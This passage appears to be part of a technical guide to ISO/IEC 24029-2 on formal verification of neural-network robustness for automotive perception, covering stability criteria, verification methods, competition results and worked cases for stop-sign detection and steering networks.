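Stability alone is an incomplete goal, because a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly stable. The standard's definitions therefore distinguish noise, which should not affect the output, from informative changes, which should. However, the published note on sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when the input changes are informative, which contradicts the definition above it. The 2022 draft described sensitivity as responding to informative changes, which is clearly the intended meaning. A supplier who copies the published note into a safety case would state the opposite of what is intended.

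Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. The supplier states what ranking is acceptable and checks whether the network's ranking matches. In the example that AZSTAND translates, the check is whether the most relevant pixels for recognising a vehicle lie on a particular part of it, such as the wheels. For the pedestrian detector, the most relevant pixels should lie on the person, not on the zebra crossing underneath, since a detector that relies on the crossing may miss people elsewhere.

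This property leaves more room for judgement than the others. Two networks can have completely different rankings that experts consider equally acceptable, and the experts may disagree. The standard therefore provides for a method of resolving conflicts, such as a vote, in the protocol for comparing networks. The check can be manual or automated. If people do the check, their verdict can become a new requirement that later tests check automatically. A safety case that uses relevance should record who made the judgement and on what grounds, because the mathematics covers only the ranking.

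Reachability describes whether a network-controlled AI agent can enter a certain set of states over a sequence of decisions. These states may be failures to avoid or goals to reach. The standard's example is an aircraft system that must never enter a collision state. An equivalent property for a network that controls automatic braking would be that the gap to the car ahead never shrinks to zero if it starts at 30 metres or more and the closing speed starts at 50 km/h or less.

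To state a reachability property, the supplier needs a set of starting states and a model of how the environment responds to each action. If the model is deterministic, the property says whether the agent can reach the states in question. If the model includes chance, the property gives the probability of reaching them. AZSTAND's text presents reachability as a way of expressing higher-level safety properties that go beyond single inputs and outputs. This makes it attractive for a safety case, since a braking network could be stable at every sample and still brake too late. For a camera network, though, the model would have to predict how the image changes as the car moves, which is much harder than predicting a gap and a speed.

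### Writing a stability criterion

The standard requires a stability criterion to define three things. For the labels of the pedestrian detector, they could look like this for one critical image x:

- Domain value space: all images x′ in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and differs from its value in x by no more than 2/255.
- Output value space: the labels "pedestrian", "vehicle", "sign" and "background".
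- Expected property: for every x′ in the domain, the network returns "pedestrian".

The choice of domain value space can determine whether the supplier needs a formal method. If every value in the image changes by the same whole number of brightness levels, up to two, the domain contains only five images: the original, two lighter ones and two darker ones. Testing all five proves the property. If each of the 921,600 values can change independently, the domain contains up to 5⁹²¹⁶⁰⁰ images, too many to test. Both domains fit the phrase "brightness changes of up to two levels", so a requirement in those words is incomplete unless it also states which pixels can change and how.

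The expected property should name the correct label, since "the label stays the same" would also hold for a network that gives the same wrong label throughout the domain. ISO/IEC acknowledges that a stability criterion relies on information about the expected output, which the developer may already have or may obtain from a simulation or a solver. For recorded images, human annotators normally provide this information, so a proof can be no more reliable than their labels.

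The right answer must also be the same throughout the domain. Dense fog can hide a pedestrian completely, and it would be unreasonable to require the label "pedestrian" for a uniformly grey image. The supplier would have to limit the domain to fog densities at which a person is still visible.

### The rotated car

The standard's example of a car image rotated by up to 5 degrees is short to write down but leaves several details open. If R_θ(x) is the image x rotated by the angle θ, the property is

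for all θ with |θ| ≤ 5°: the network labels R_θ(x) "car".

The formula's only attribute is the angle, which can take any value in its range. A tester who tries every half degree checks 21 images. Between one test and the next, a point 200 pixels from the centre moves by almost two pixels, and the label could change at an angle the tester skipped. A formal method has to cover those angles as well.

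Many tools work with boxes of pixel changes, but replacing the rotation with such a box can alter the property drastically. Over the full 5 degrees, the same point moves by about 17 pixels. A pixel near the outline of a dark car against a bright sky may therefore be dark at one angle and bright at another, so a box that contains all the rotated images has to allow almost any value there. The box then also contains images that no rotation could produce, including some in which parts of the outline have disappeared. A proof over the box would still be valid for the rotations, but an attempt to find one is much less likely to succeed.

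The supplier also has to specify how the software calculates pixel values after the rotation and how it fills the empty corners, since both affect which images belong to the domain. The 5-degree limit is only an example, and a real limit would need a reason, such as the tolerance of the camera mounting plus the tilt of the car on an uneven road.

Under 5.3.2 of ISO/IEC 24029-2, a stability criterion establishes a property over a whole domain, not just for a set of examples. For a local property, that domain is only the neighbourhood of one sample, so the guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset, which the standard describes as a drawback. A safety case that claims stability in rain on the basis of 500 proofs of local properties therefore covers a far larger domain than the proofs do. An assessor can detect this by comparing the claim with the domain value space in each criterion.

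### When a stability criterion is unsuitable

ISO/IEC 24029-2 recommends using stability properties where the expected behaviour is regular and advises against using them on chaotic systems, where they are not relevant. It does not define "regular" or "chaotic". In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start leads to a large difference later, so the correct output changes sharply with the input, and a network that kept its output stable would be wrong.

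Most recognition tasks are regular in this sense, since a pedestrian remains a pedestrian when the light changes slightly. Forecasting where ten road users will be in 20 seconds is less suited to a stability criterion. If one cyclist brakes slightly earlier, a driver may let another car in, and the scene can develop differently. A supplier of such a forecasting network could reasonably cite this advice to justify leaving out a stability criterion, but the argument would not work for the part of the same system that detects the cyclist.

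Even where regularity is hard to establish, the standard allows a stability property to be used to compare networks if the three conditions in the table are met. The earlier example compared a network before and after robust training, with proofs for 300 and then 450 of 500 critical images. This comparison meets the conditions if both networks perform the same task and the supplier uses the same 500 images, tolerance and expected property for both. If the second run allowed changes of only one level, the increase in proofs might come entirely from the easier criterion.

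### Parts 1 and 3 of the series

Part 1, the technical report of 2021, covers the planning that comes before a criterion. It divides methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, and include field trials. According to the report, people combine methods in practice. Its typical workflow starts with robustness goals and the metrics for judging them, which the relevant stakeholders may have to approve, followed by a test plan. The supplier could use that approval step to agree the 500 images and the tolerance with the carmaker before anyone runs a verification tool.

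Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft dated December 2025. In it, ISO/IEC calls statistical methods complementary as well, because they can explore a wider range of conditions than formal methods, which demonstrate performance under local variations. The draft restates the four properties in slightly different terms. It also notes that formal methods need a detailed specification of the expected response beforehand, whereas some statistical methods can take those expectations from the data.

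The two parts can lead to different verdicts on the same network. Under one method in the draft, the supplier sets a threshold in advance, applies a defined change to many test images and counts the failures. If the threshold is 1% and 40 of 10,000 altered images fail, the failure rate is 0.4%, and the supplier has to consider the network robust for that property. But if those 40 images lie within domains for which the supplier has written stability criteria, each is a counterexample that refutes the relevant criterion. The results are compatible because one describes how often failures occur in a sample and the other whether any exist, but a safety case that uses "robust" for both will confuse its readers.

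ISO/IEC acknowledges in the draft that statistical methods are not sound, meaning that they cannot guarantee the absence of failures, but says they can explore the entire input space and provide counterexamples. It is more cautious about reachability, because a statistical search can miss sequences that lead to a forbidden state, and the probability of a miss is hard to estimate. It therefore recommends statistical methods for reachability only where the output space has few enough dimensions and the supplier tests enough sequences.

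The draft also lists ISO/IEC 24029-2 as a normative reference, but this would not oblige users of Part 3 to produce proofs. The passages that mention Part 2 refer readers to it for further detail, and none requires a formal method.

### European status and use in automotive rules

ISO/IEC 24029-2 was meant to become a European standard. ISO/IEC prepared it with the joint AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, under the Vienna Agreement on cooperation between ISO and CEN. The British draft of July 2022 had the title BS EN ISO/IEC 24029-2 ("EN" stands for a European standard). BSI also invited comments on a proposal to adopt the document, in *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*.

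European adoption of Part 2 seems to have stalled. In an archived copy from December 2024, its catalogue entry, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, still showed a preliminary stage dated January 2023. The published British edition is called BS ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, without "EN", and the Danish and Norwegian editions also take the text directly from ISO/IEC. CEN/CENELEC did adopt Part 1, publishing *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) as an identical European technical report in December 2023. The entry for Part 2 may have changed since the 2024 copy, so an assessor who needs its current status would need to check the CEN catalogue.

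No known automotive standard or regulation makes ISO/IEC 24029-2 binding either. ISO/PAS 8800 mentions only Part 1 in its introduction, as possible guidance. The standard is therefore most likely to become binding through a contract. If the contract requires only "conformity with ISO/IEC 24029-2", a supplier who uses no formal methods can argue that none of the requirements apply. A carmaker who wants proofs should specify the property, the images and the permitted changes, and require the supplier to prove the property by a formal method in accordance with the standard.

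## Choosing and running a formal method under ISO/IEC 24029-2

After writing a stability criterion, the supplier chooses a tool that can prove or refute it. ISO/IEC describes the usual procedure in three steps: model every possible behaviour of the system, express the requirement mathematically, and apply a formal method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. For an image classifier, modelling takes little work because the trained network is already a mathematical function.

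### The method families

Clause 6 groups the methods into solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. They can be compared by whether they are sound, meaning they never report a false proof, and complete, meaning they always reach a verdict given enough time. A safety case depends on soundness, because a false proof could hide a real hazard. Incompleteness is less serious, since it only makes some results inconclusive.

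| Family | Suitable networks | Sound? | Complete? | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solvers | Piecewise linear and binarised networks of modest size | Yes | Yes | Can double with every neuron that might be on or off |
| Abstract interpretation | Almost any, including recurrent networks and transformers | Yes | No, unless the tool also splits the problem | Lowest; the simplest form takes little more than running the network |
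| Reachability analysis | Small networks that control a physical system | Yes, for the chosen model of the environment | Usually not | Grows with the number of time steps and state variables |
| Model checking | Recurrent networks, by way of a finite substitute | Only for the substitute | Only for the substitute | Multiplies with every variable in the model |

These ratings are for the methods in theory, and a tool that implements one can still contain bugs or make rounding errors. ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can scale poorly but considers them applicable to all types of neural network.

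### A network small enough to check by hand

A tiny network is enough to produce all three outcomes. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₂ − 2h₁.

Suppose y is the network's score for "pedestrian" minus its score for "background", so the network returns "pedestrian" whenever y > 0. At the original input (0.5, 0.5), y is 0.5. The supplier wants to prove that y stays above zero when each input changes independently by up to 0.1, so that both lie in [0.4, 0.6].

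### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation replaces the individual inputs with a simple shape that contains them all, then calculates a shape that contains everything each layer can produce. On neural networks it usually takes the form of bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the layers and returns a range the output cannot leave. With plain intervals, the calculation has three steps:

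1. x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so h₁ lies in [0, 0.2].
2. x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies in [0.3, 0.7], so h₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7].
3. y is therefore at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1 and at most 0.7 − 0 = 0.7.

The result is inconclusive because the range [−0.1, 0.7] includes negative values that the network may never produce. It cannot produce −0.1, because h₂ is 0.3 only if both inputs are 0.4, while h₁ is 0.2 only if x₁ is 0.6. The intervals do not capture the fact that both neurons depend on x₁.

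More elaborate shapes preserve some of this information. Ladner (2024), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Environments*, explains how to do this with zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each gᵢ is a fixed direction. Two neurons that depend on the same input share the same βᵢ. A weighted sum turns one zonotope into another without any loss of precision. For a non-linear function, the tool finds the range of each neuron's input, approximates the function by a straight line over that range, calculates the largest error and enlarges the shape by that amount.

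A straight line is enough to settle the example. When x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2], h₁ is never more than (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)/2. Substituting this gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) = 2x₂ − 0.7 ≥ 0.1.

This time x₁ cancels out, and the result is a proof. Methods such as CROWN, which ISO/IEC lists for piecewise linear networks, apply linear bounds like this one to every layer. For harder cases, Ladner replaces the lines with curved polynomials and can verify an image classifier under stronger noise.

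The shape also affects the answer to an open-ended stability property. If each input can change by up to r, intervals give a lower bound of 0.5 − 6r for y, while the true minimum is 0.5 − 4r (for r up to 0.25). The network therefore tolerates any change below 0.125, but intervals prove this only below about 0.083. A supplier who reported the interval result as the network's tolerance would understate it by a third.

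According to ISO/IEC, researchers have also used abstract interpretation to prove local robustness for recurrent networks that classify images, audio and motion-sensor data. Transformers are harder to verify because their self-attention layers weigh each part of the input against the others, which means the tool has to bound operations that combine several uncertain quantities.

### Solvers

A solver searches for an input that breaks the property. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver receives the network's equations, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the property, here y ≤ 0. If it finds values that satisfy all three, they are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the property is proved.

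In the example, the solver can split the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.5, which is smallest at (0.6, 0.4), where it equals 0.1.

The exact minimum is 0.1, so this is also a proof. Mixed-integer linear programming performs the same split with a variable d that can only be 0 or 1. Writing z for x₁ − x₂, the constraints are

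h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ 0.2d, h₁ ≤ z + 0.2(1 − d).

Setting d = 0 forces h₁ to zero, and d = 1 forces it to equal z. The solver minimises y over both settings. The 0.2 in the constraints comes from the interval bounds. These bounds also show that the input to h₂ is always positive, so that neuron needs no split.

Suppose the supplier now allows changes of up to 0.2, so that both inputs lie in [0.3, 0.7]. At (0.7, 0.3), h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 0.5 and y is −0.3. This point is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Many tools look for such points with a quick search before they attempt a proof.

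The main drawback of solvers is the amount of computation they can require. If 50 neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or more than a million billion. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that neural network verification is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

Current tools reduce the number of cases by combining the two families. They propagate bounds first, split the problem only where the result is inconclusive, and propagate bounds again in each part, a method called branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools are converging on this method, run on graphics processors. In a safety case, "abstract interpretation" may therefore refer to a tool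 that also splits the problem, so an assessor should ask which settings the supplier used.

Binarised networks restrict most of their parameters to two values. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to translate such a network exactly into a Boolean formula, which a solver for logical formulas or integer programs can then check.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis applies when a network's output affects its next input, as in automatic braking. The tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output over that set, uses a model of the vehicle to calculate every state that could follow, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the tool has proved the property for the modelled period.

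An adaptive cruise control benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues shows the scale of such a problem. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and takes as inputs the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. The initial gap is between 79 and 100 metres. The car ahead then slows suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. The network acts every 0.1 seconds, so the tool must repeat the calculation 50 times. Each repetition can add some impossible states to the computed set, and this excess can accumulate until the result is inconclusive.

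The tools also have to compute how the physical system changes between control actions. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error range. immrax treats the controller as acting continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so its results apply to a slightly different system. An assessor should check such modelling assumptions, because a proof about the model may not hold for the car.

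Clause 6 treats non-deterministic environments separately. For these, the supplier also has to justify the model's probabilities, usually with traffic data. An example is the probability that the car ahead brakes hard.

### Model checking

The published standard defines model checking as "formal expression of a theory". This cannot be right, because the phrase does not describe a method. In the 2022 ISO/IEC draft, the same words defined "model", so an editing error probably attached them to the wrong term. Model checking normally means exploring every state a model can reach to check whether any violates a stated property. A supplier should use that meaning in the safety case instead of the published definition.

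ISO/IEC 24029-2 mentions model checking for recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next. A network that tracks a pedestrian across camera frames could work this way. A recurrent network can behave like a machine with infinitely many states. A model checker cannot list them all, so a developer trains a finite automaton to imitate the network and checks this "shadow model" instead.

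However, the proof then covers only the automaton. Even if the automaton matched the network on 10,000 test sequences, the network could behave differently on the next one. The supplier would need separate evidence of how closely the two agree, and the result would be proven for the network only if that evidence is itself a proof. The automaton also has to stay small, because a model with ten variables of ten values each has ten billion states.

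### What current tools can verify

Kaulen and colleagues report that the winning tool at the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, solved all 186 problems on small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft and 175 of 200 on an image classifier with 3.6 million parameters. For a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, it proved 61 of 72 properties, but the images measured only 52 by 52 pixels and the property required only one box to keep finding the object. On binarised networks for German traffic signs, it found counterexamples to 43 of 45 properties and proved none. It also solved all 18 problems on VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, although some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The camera image in the running example has six times as many values, and on the one benchmark with even larger inputs, all six properties were false.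 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tool won again in 2026, when 13 tools took part. At least half of the participants voted to include the YOLO, VGG16 and traffic-sign benchmarks in the main track, which had left them out in 2025. For the supplier, proofs are therefore realistic for a small classifier that labels cropped images of pedestrians, but much less so for a complete detector at full camera resolution.

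### What to do with a proof

Before putting a proof in the safety case, the supplier should check that the tool is sound in the mode the supplier used. Some competition tools return "proofs" that are estimates. SobolBox samples the inputs and infers the output range from the samples, so its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

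In the 2025 results, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems on one image benchmark, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. When the organisers accepted counterexamples within a small rounding tolerance, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. NNV's statistical method may be the reason, but Kaulen and colleagues do not state which method it used on this benchmark.

Tools designed to be sound can also report false proofs. Every problem in one of the competition's benchmarks contains a hidden counterexample, so any proof reported on it is false. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed this benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples with its own tool.

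Competition rankings provide some reassurance, since one wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct ones earn, but they do not replace a review of the software. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, took two months to build with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Repeating important proofs with a second tool that shares little code with the first is a practical safeguard, and the competition's standard file formats for networks and properties make this fairly easy. The supplier should archive the network and property files and record the tool version, settings and hardware, so that an assessor can repeat the run.

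### What to do with a counterexample

A counterexample needs to be replayed on the processor that will run the network in the car, because different hardware can round numbers differently. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Their 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the permitted set but accept an output that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001. Such a counterexample earns points but does not refute another tool's proof.

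The same problem affects proofs, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic. A proof that the lead stays just above zero may not hold on the car's processor. The supplier can allow for this by requiring a margin, such as y > 0.001 instead of y > 0, provided the margin exceeds the largest rounding error. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor, though its developers do not make the same claim for graphics processors.

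If the failure is real, the next step is to check whether the property was reasonable. A counterexample in which fog completely hides the pedestrian suggests that the domain was badly chosen, but if the pedestrian is clearly visible, the network probably has a weakness. The supplier can then retrain the network, add a safeguard elsewhere in the system or restrict the conditions of use.

Another option is to reduce the tolerance. In the small network, any tolerance below 0.125 would remove the counterexample. But unless there is an independent reason for the new limit, the requirement only describes what the network can already do.

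### What to do with an inconclusive result

If the result is inconclusive, the supplier should look further for both a counterexample and a proof. It can first search harder for a counterexample, which often takes little compute, and then try tighter bounds, more splitting or a longer time limit. In the small network, replacing intervals with straight lines was enough.

If this fails, changing the network may be easier than improving the tool. The competition includes networks trained with interval bounds or zonotopes to make later verification easier as well as to improve robustness. However, retraining means repeating every earlier proof.

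The safety case needs to report inconclusive results separately. Suppose a tool proves the property for 420 of 500 critical images, refutes it for 30 and reaches no verdict on 50. The supplier can claim proven robustness for 84% of the images. Claiming 94% would count the 50 undecided images as proven. Tests can provide other evidence about those 50 images.

### Formal methods during development

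Clause 7 covers the network's life cycle from design to operation. A retailer's catalogue summary of ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes the life-cycle steps as recommendations, so an assessor who wants to enforce a step should check whether the licensed text uses "shall" or "should" for it.

For design and development, the standard covers identifying the features that the network recognises and checking separability. An engineer can examine the pedestrian detector's features by fixing the pixels on the person and varying only the background, for instance by up to ten brightness levels. If the label provably stays "pedestrian", no background change of this size can make the network miss that person. A counterexample suggests that the network relies on something else in the scene, such as the zebra crossing.

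Separability concerns whether the network can keep the classes apart. The supplier can first check whether the requirement allows any network to do so. Suppose an image of a pedestrian and an image of an empty road differ by at most four brightness levels in every pixel value. A third image lies within two levels of both. No network can meet two-level stability criteria for both original images, because it would have to give the third image both labels. Finding such pairs before training takes much less effort than discovering afterwards that some proofs can never succeed.

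### Coverage and perturbation impact

For verification and validation, Clause 7 deals with covering parts of the input domain and measuring the impact of perturbations. Coverage is useful when a property holds in most of the domain but not all of it. In the small network, the supplier could divide the larger box, [0.3, 0.7] for both inputs, into four equal squares. The property holds in both squares where x₂ is at least 0.5, with a minimum lead of 0.3. The other two squares each contain a counterexample.

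The proofs therefore cover 50% of the box. Most of the other half also satisfies the property, since only about 9% of the whole box violates it, and smaller squares would bring the proven share closer to 91%. These percentages don't measure how often the network would fail on the road.

The supplier cannot divide a camera image's domain pixel by pixel, because even halving the range of every value would create far too many parts, but it can divide the domain by attribute. For example, 40 one-level intervals cover a uniform brightness offset from −20 to +20 levels, and the tool can verify each interval separately.

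For each image and type of change, the supplier can measure perturbation impact by recording the largest tolerance that has a proof of robustness and the smallest that has a counterexample. The true limit lies between these two values, which would be about 0.083 and 0.125 for the small network with interval bounds. A wide gap suggests a weak tool, while low values for both suggest a fragile network. Comparing the results for noise, brightness and rotation shows where further training would help most.

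### Deployment and monitoring

The network in the car may differ from the one the supplier verified, because engineers often compress a network before deployment by storing its weights with fewer digits. Suppose coarse rounding changes the weight 2 in the small network to 2.5. The lead at (0.6, 0.4) then falls from 0.1 to zero, and the earlier proof no longer applies. The supplier should therefore verify the compressed version, or prove how far its outputs can differ from those of the original.

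For the operation phase, Clause 7 covers robustness on the domain of operation and changes in robustness. Practically no new camera image will lie within two brightness levels of any of 500 verified images, so a car cannot usefully check for that, but it can check the attributes that define the broader domain, such as the height of the sun or the size of the pedestrian in pixels. If the supplier assumed that pedestrians are at least 60 pixels tall and fleet data show many smaller ones at distances that matter for braking, the domain and the evidence based on it need to change.

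Repeating the proofs after an update need not take long. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, which the competition uses for several image benchmarks, 500 images take at most 14 hours on one graphics processor. The supplier should compare the results image by image, because the total can stay at 450 proofs even if the update gained 20 and lost 20 others, including some for the most dangerous scenes.

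## Two worked cases: a stop-sign detector and a steering network

Two published cases show what robustness evidence for a camera network can look like. In the BSI report, Hawkins takes a traffic-sign detector through ISO/PAS 8800, from a vehicle requirement to a result on fog. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) applies bound propagation to four small networks that steer a simulated car, and compares the bounds with how the car drives. The BSI case contains less proof than its wording suggests. The steering study does contain proofs, but their value as safety evidence depends on several modelling choices.

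### From missed stop signs to mean average precision

Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs that a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Together with the number of signs it is likely to pass, this gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, and the vehicle needs enough detections, early enough, to stop comfortably. Hawkins derives three requirements for the network:

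- It detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres.
- The probability of detecting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% per frame.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The BSI report's wording of the requirement on false detections is ambiguous, so the list follows *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal article that uses the same example. Neither publication gives an acceptable number of missed signs, so a reader cannot check whether 95% is strict enough.

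The 95% figure also does not restrict how misses may cluster. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 170 frames in that time. Missing eight or nine of them at random would hardly matter. But a network that detects 19 signs in every frame and misses the twentieth completely also reaches 95%. Fog makes such clusters more likely because it affects every frame of an approach.

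Next, Hawkins combines the three requirements into one number that a developer can calculate from labelled images, the mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box closely enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The detector also gives each box a confidence score. Lowering the minimum score for a detection finds more signs but usually admits more false detections. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots the share of detections that are correct against the share of signs found, and mAP is its mean over the classes. For stop signs, Hawkins requires an mAP of at least 0.90.

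This threshold does not guarantee the required 95%. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the other 10%, has an mAP of exactly 0.90. If all the images show signs within 80 metres, it meets the mAP requirement but violates the safety requirement behind it.

Hawkins acknowledges that the developer has to justify the threshold, but the justification he outlines for the 1.2 metres would show only that a box with too little overlap is also too far from the sign's true position. The safety argument needs the converse, that every box more than 1.2 metres off has too little overlap to count as correct. An assessor should check this step before looking at any robustness result, because even a flawless proof about mAP would leave this gap in the safety argument.

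### The robustness requirement and the haze result

The robustness requirement extends the 0.90 to 1,728 combinations of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The levels of rain and fog are given only in words, from "none" to "high", so they do not yet define a domain that a tool could verify.

Hawkins wants the detector to perform at least as well in fog as a competent human driver. He uses DeepCert, a tool that he says provides "test and formal verification evidence", to find the level of fog at which the detector fails. The selected network keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

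DeepCert calculates haze by mixing every pixel value x with a fog colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

A haze level ε of 0 leaves the image unchanged, 0.5 halves all contrast, and 1 turns the image into a single solid colour. Hawkins does not convert ε into a fog density, but the standard physical model of fog allows a rough conversion. In that model, an object at distance d has a haze level of 1 − e^(−βd), where β describes the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, or 3.912/β.

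For a sign 80 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 450 metres. If visibility is only 100 metres, the haze level for the same sign is 0.96, and it drops to 0.5 only when the car is within 18 metres. The result therefore supports operation in light fog at best. Hawkins allows the supplier to renegotiate the requirement so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog. A limit in metres of visibility would be more useful to the vehicle team than "0.5".

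### What DeepCert tested and what it proved

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) built *DeepCert*, a two-mode tool for image classifiers. Test mode applies one haze level at a time and searches for the level at which the label becomes wrong. It starts at 0.5, moves to 0.25 if the label was wrong or 0.75 if it was right, and keeps halving the interval until only a narrow range remains.

Formal mode treats the haze level as an unknown between 0 and a chosen maximum. A solver called Marabou then either proves that the network keeps the right label over the whole range or finds a haze level at which it fails.

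The table compares the BSI case with the experiments on traffic signs in the DeepCert paper.

| | BSI case | DeepCert, test mode | DeepCert, formal mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | YOLO object detector | Six classifiers | The two smallest classifiers |
| Task | Find and label stop signs in road images | Label seven kinds of speed-limit sign in images of 32 by 32 pixels | The same |
| Measure | mAP over a dataset | Accuracy over a test set of 4,110 images | The label of each of 30 images |
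| Changes | Haze | Haze, contrast and blur | Haze and independent pixel changes |

The proofs cover 30 images of 70 km/h signs on networks with accuracies of 82% and 85%. Paterson, Wu and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks, 3A and 3B, with accuracies above 98%, but did not verify them formally. Hawkins calls the selected network "Model 3b", so the haze curve in the BSI report may come from 3B, a classifier that has no class for stop signs. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues call the corresponding curve in their article an "illustrative example". Neither publication reports a proof about the YOLO detector, so the BSI case is best read as a template for such evidence.

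For a classifier, proofs about single images can support a claim about average accuracy. If Marabou proved the right label for 950 of 1,000 images at every haze level up to 0.5, accuracy on those 1,000 images would be at least 95% throughout that range, even if each image had a different haze level. mAP cannot be bounded as simply, because it depends on the position of every box and on how the confidence scores rank across all the images.

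On the 30 speed-limit signs, formal mode found the same haze limits as test mode. Paterson, Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found one image where the two modes disagreed. The network labelled a truck "automobile" at a haze level of 0.0723, returned to "truck" at 0.18 and failed again at 0.365. Test mode reported only 0.365, about five times the level of the first failure, because its halving search had found the right label at 0.25 and did not test lower levels.

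The tests also gave misleading robustness results for 50 km/h signs. Both convolutional networks label a solid haze-coloured image "50 km/h", so these signs appear almost unaffected by haze, even at a haze level of 1, where the image no longer contains a sign.

### Why the detector has no proof

Hawkins describes the detector as if one part drew the boxes and a separate classifier labelled their contents. The supplier could verify such a classifier with DeepCert, but YOLO predicts boxes and labels together, so it has no separate classifier to verify.

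Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes need a different method and name the one in Raviv, Elboher and colleagues (2024), *Formal Verification of Object Detection*. They also say that formal methods do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network that processes 640 by 640 pixel images. According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest graphics card in the 2026 verification competition has 24 GB.

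Earlier proofs for detectors also leave out non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. When several boxes with the same label overlap strongly, this step keeps the one with the highest confidence. A proof that one box stays correct therefore does not guarantee that the detector reports it, because a badly placed box with higher confidence can displace it. The simplified YOLO benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues has this gap because its property concerns the network's 845 raw boxes, before any suppression.

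Newer work has not removed this limitation. *IoUCert* verifies the location of a bounding box, but only for a single object. *LipSSD* (2026) states that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

Liu and colleagues instead offer a statistical guarantee for the complete detector. They sample altered images, estimate the range of the network's outputs and then verify non-maximum suppression over that range. Their formula requires 1,983 samples in the main sampling step for 99% confidence that the estimated range contains at least 99% of the outputs. This evidence is more realistic for a full-size detector at present, but it cannot exclude a rare failure.

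### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues avoid these difficulties by choosing a simpler task. Each of their four networks receives a small camera image and returns one number, the steering angle. The car drives at a constant 20 mph in CARLA, an open-source simulator, on a highway loop and an urban main road. For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear images only ("clear-trained") and one on clear, fog, night and low-sun images ("mixed-trained"). To keep the networks small enough to verify, the researchers trained them to imitate a larger network. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, which are neurons that replace negative numbers with zero.

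The domain consists of blends between two images from exactly the same camera position:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

At s = 0 this is the clear image, and at s = 1 it is the image CARLA renders for fog, night or low sun. The strength s is the only unknown, whereas a box of pixel changes around one of the highway images would have 7,056.

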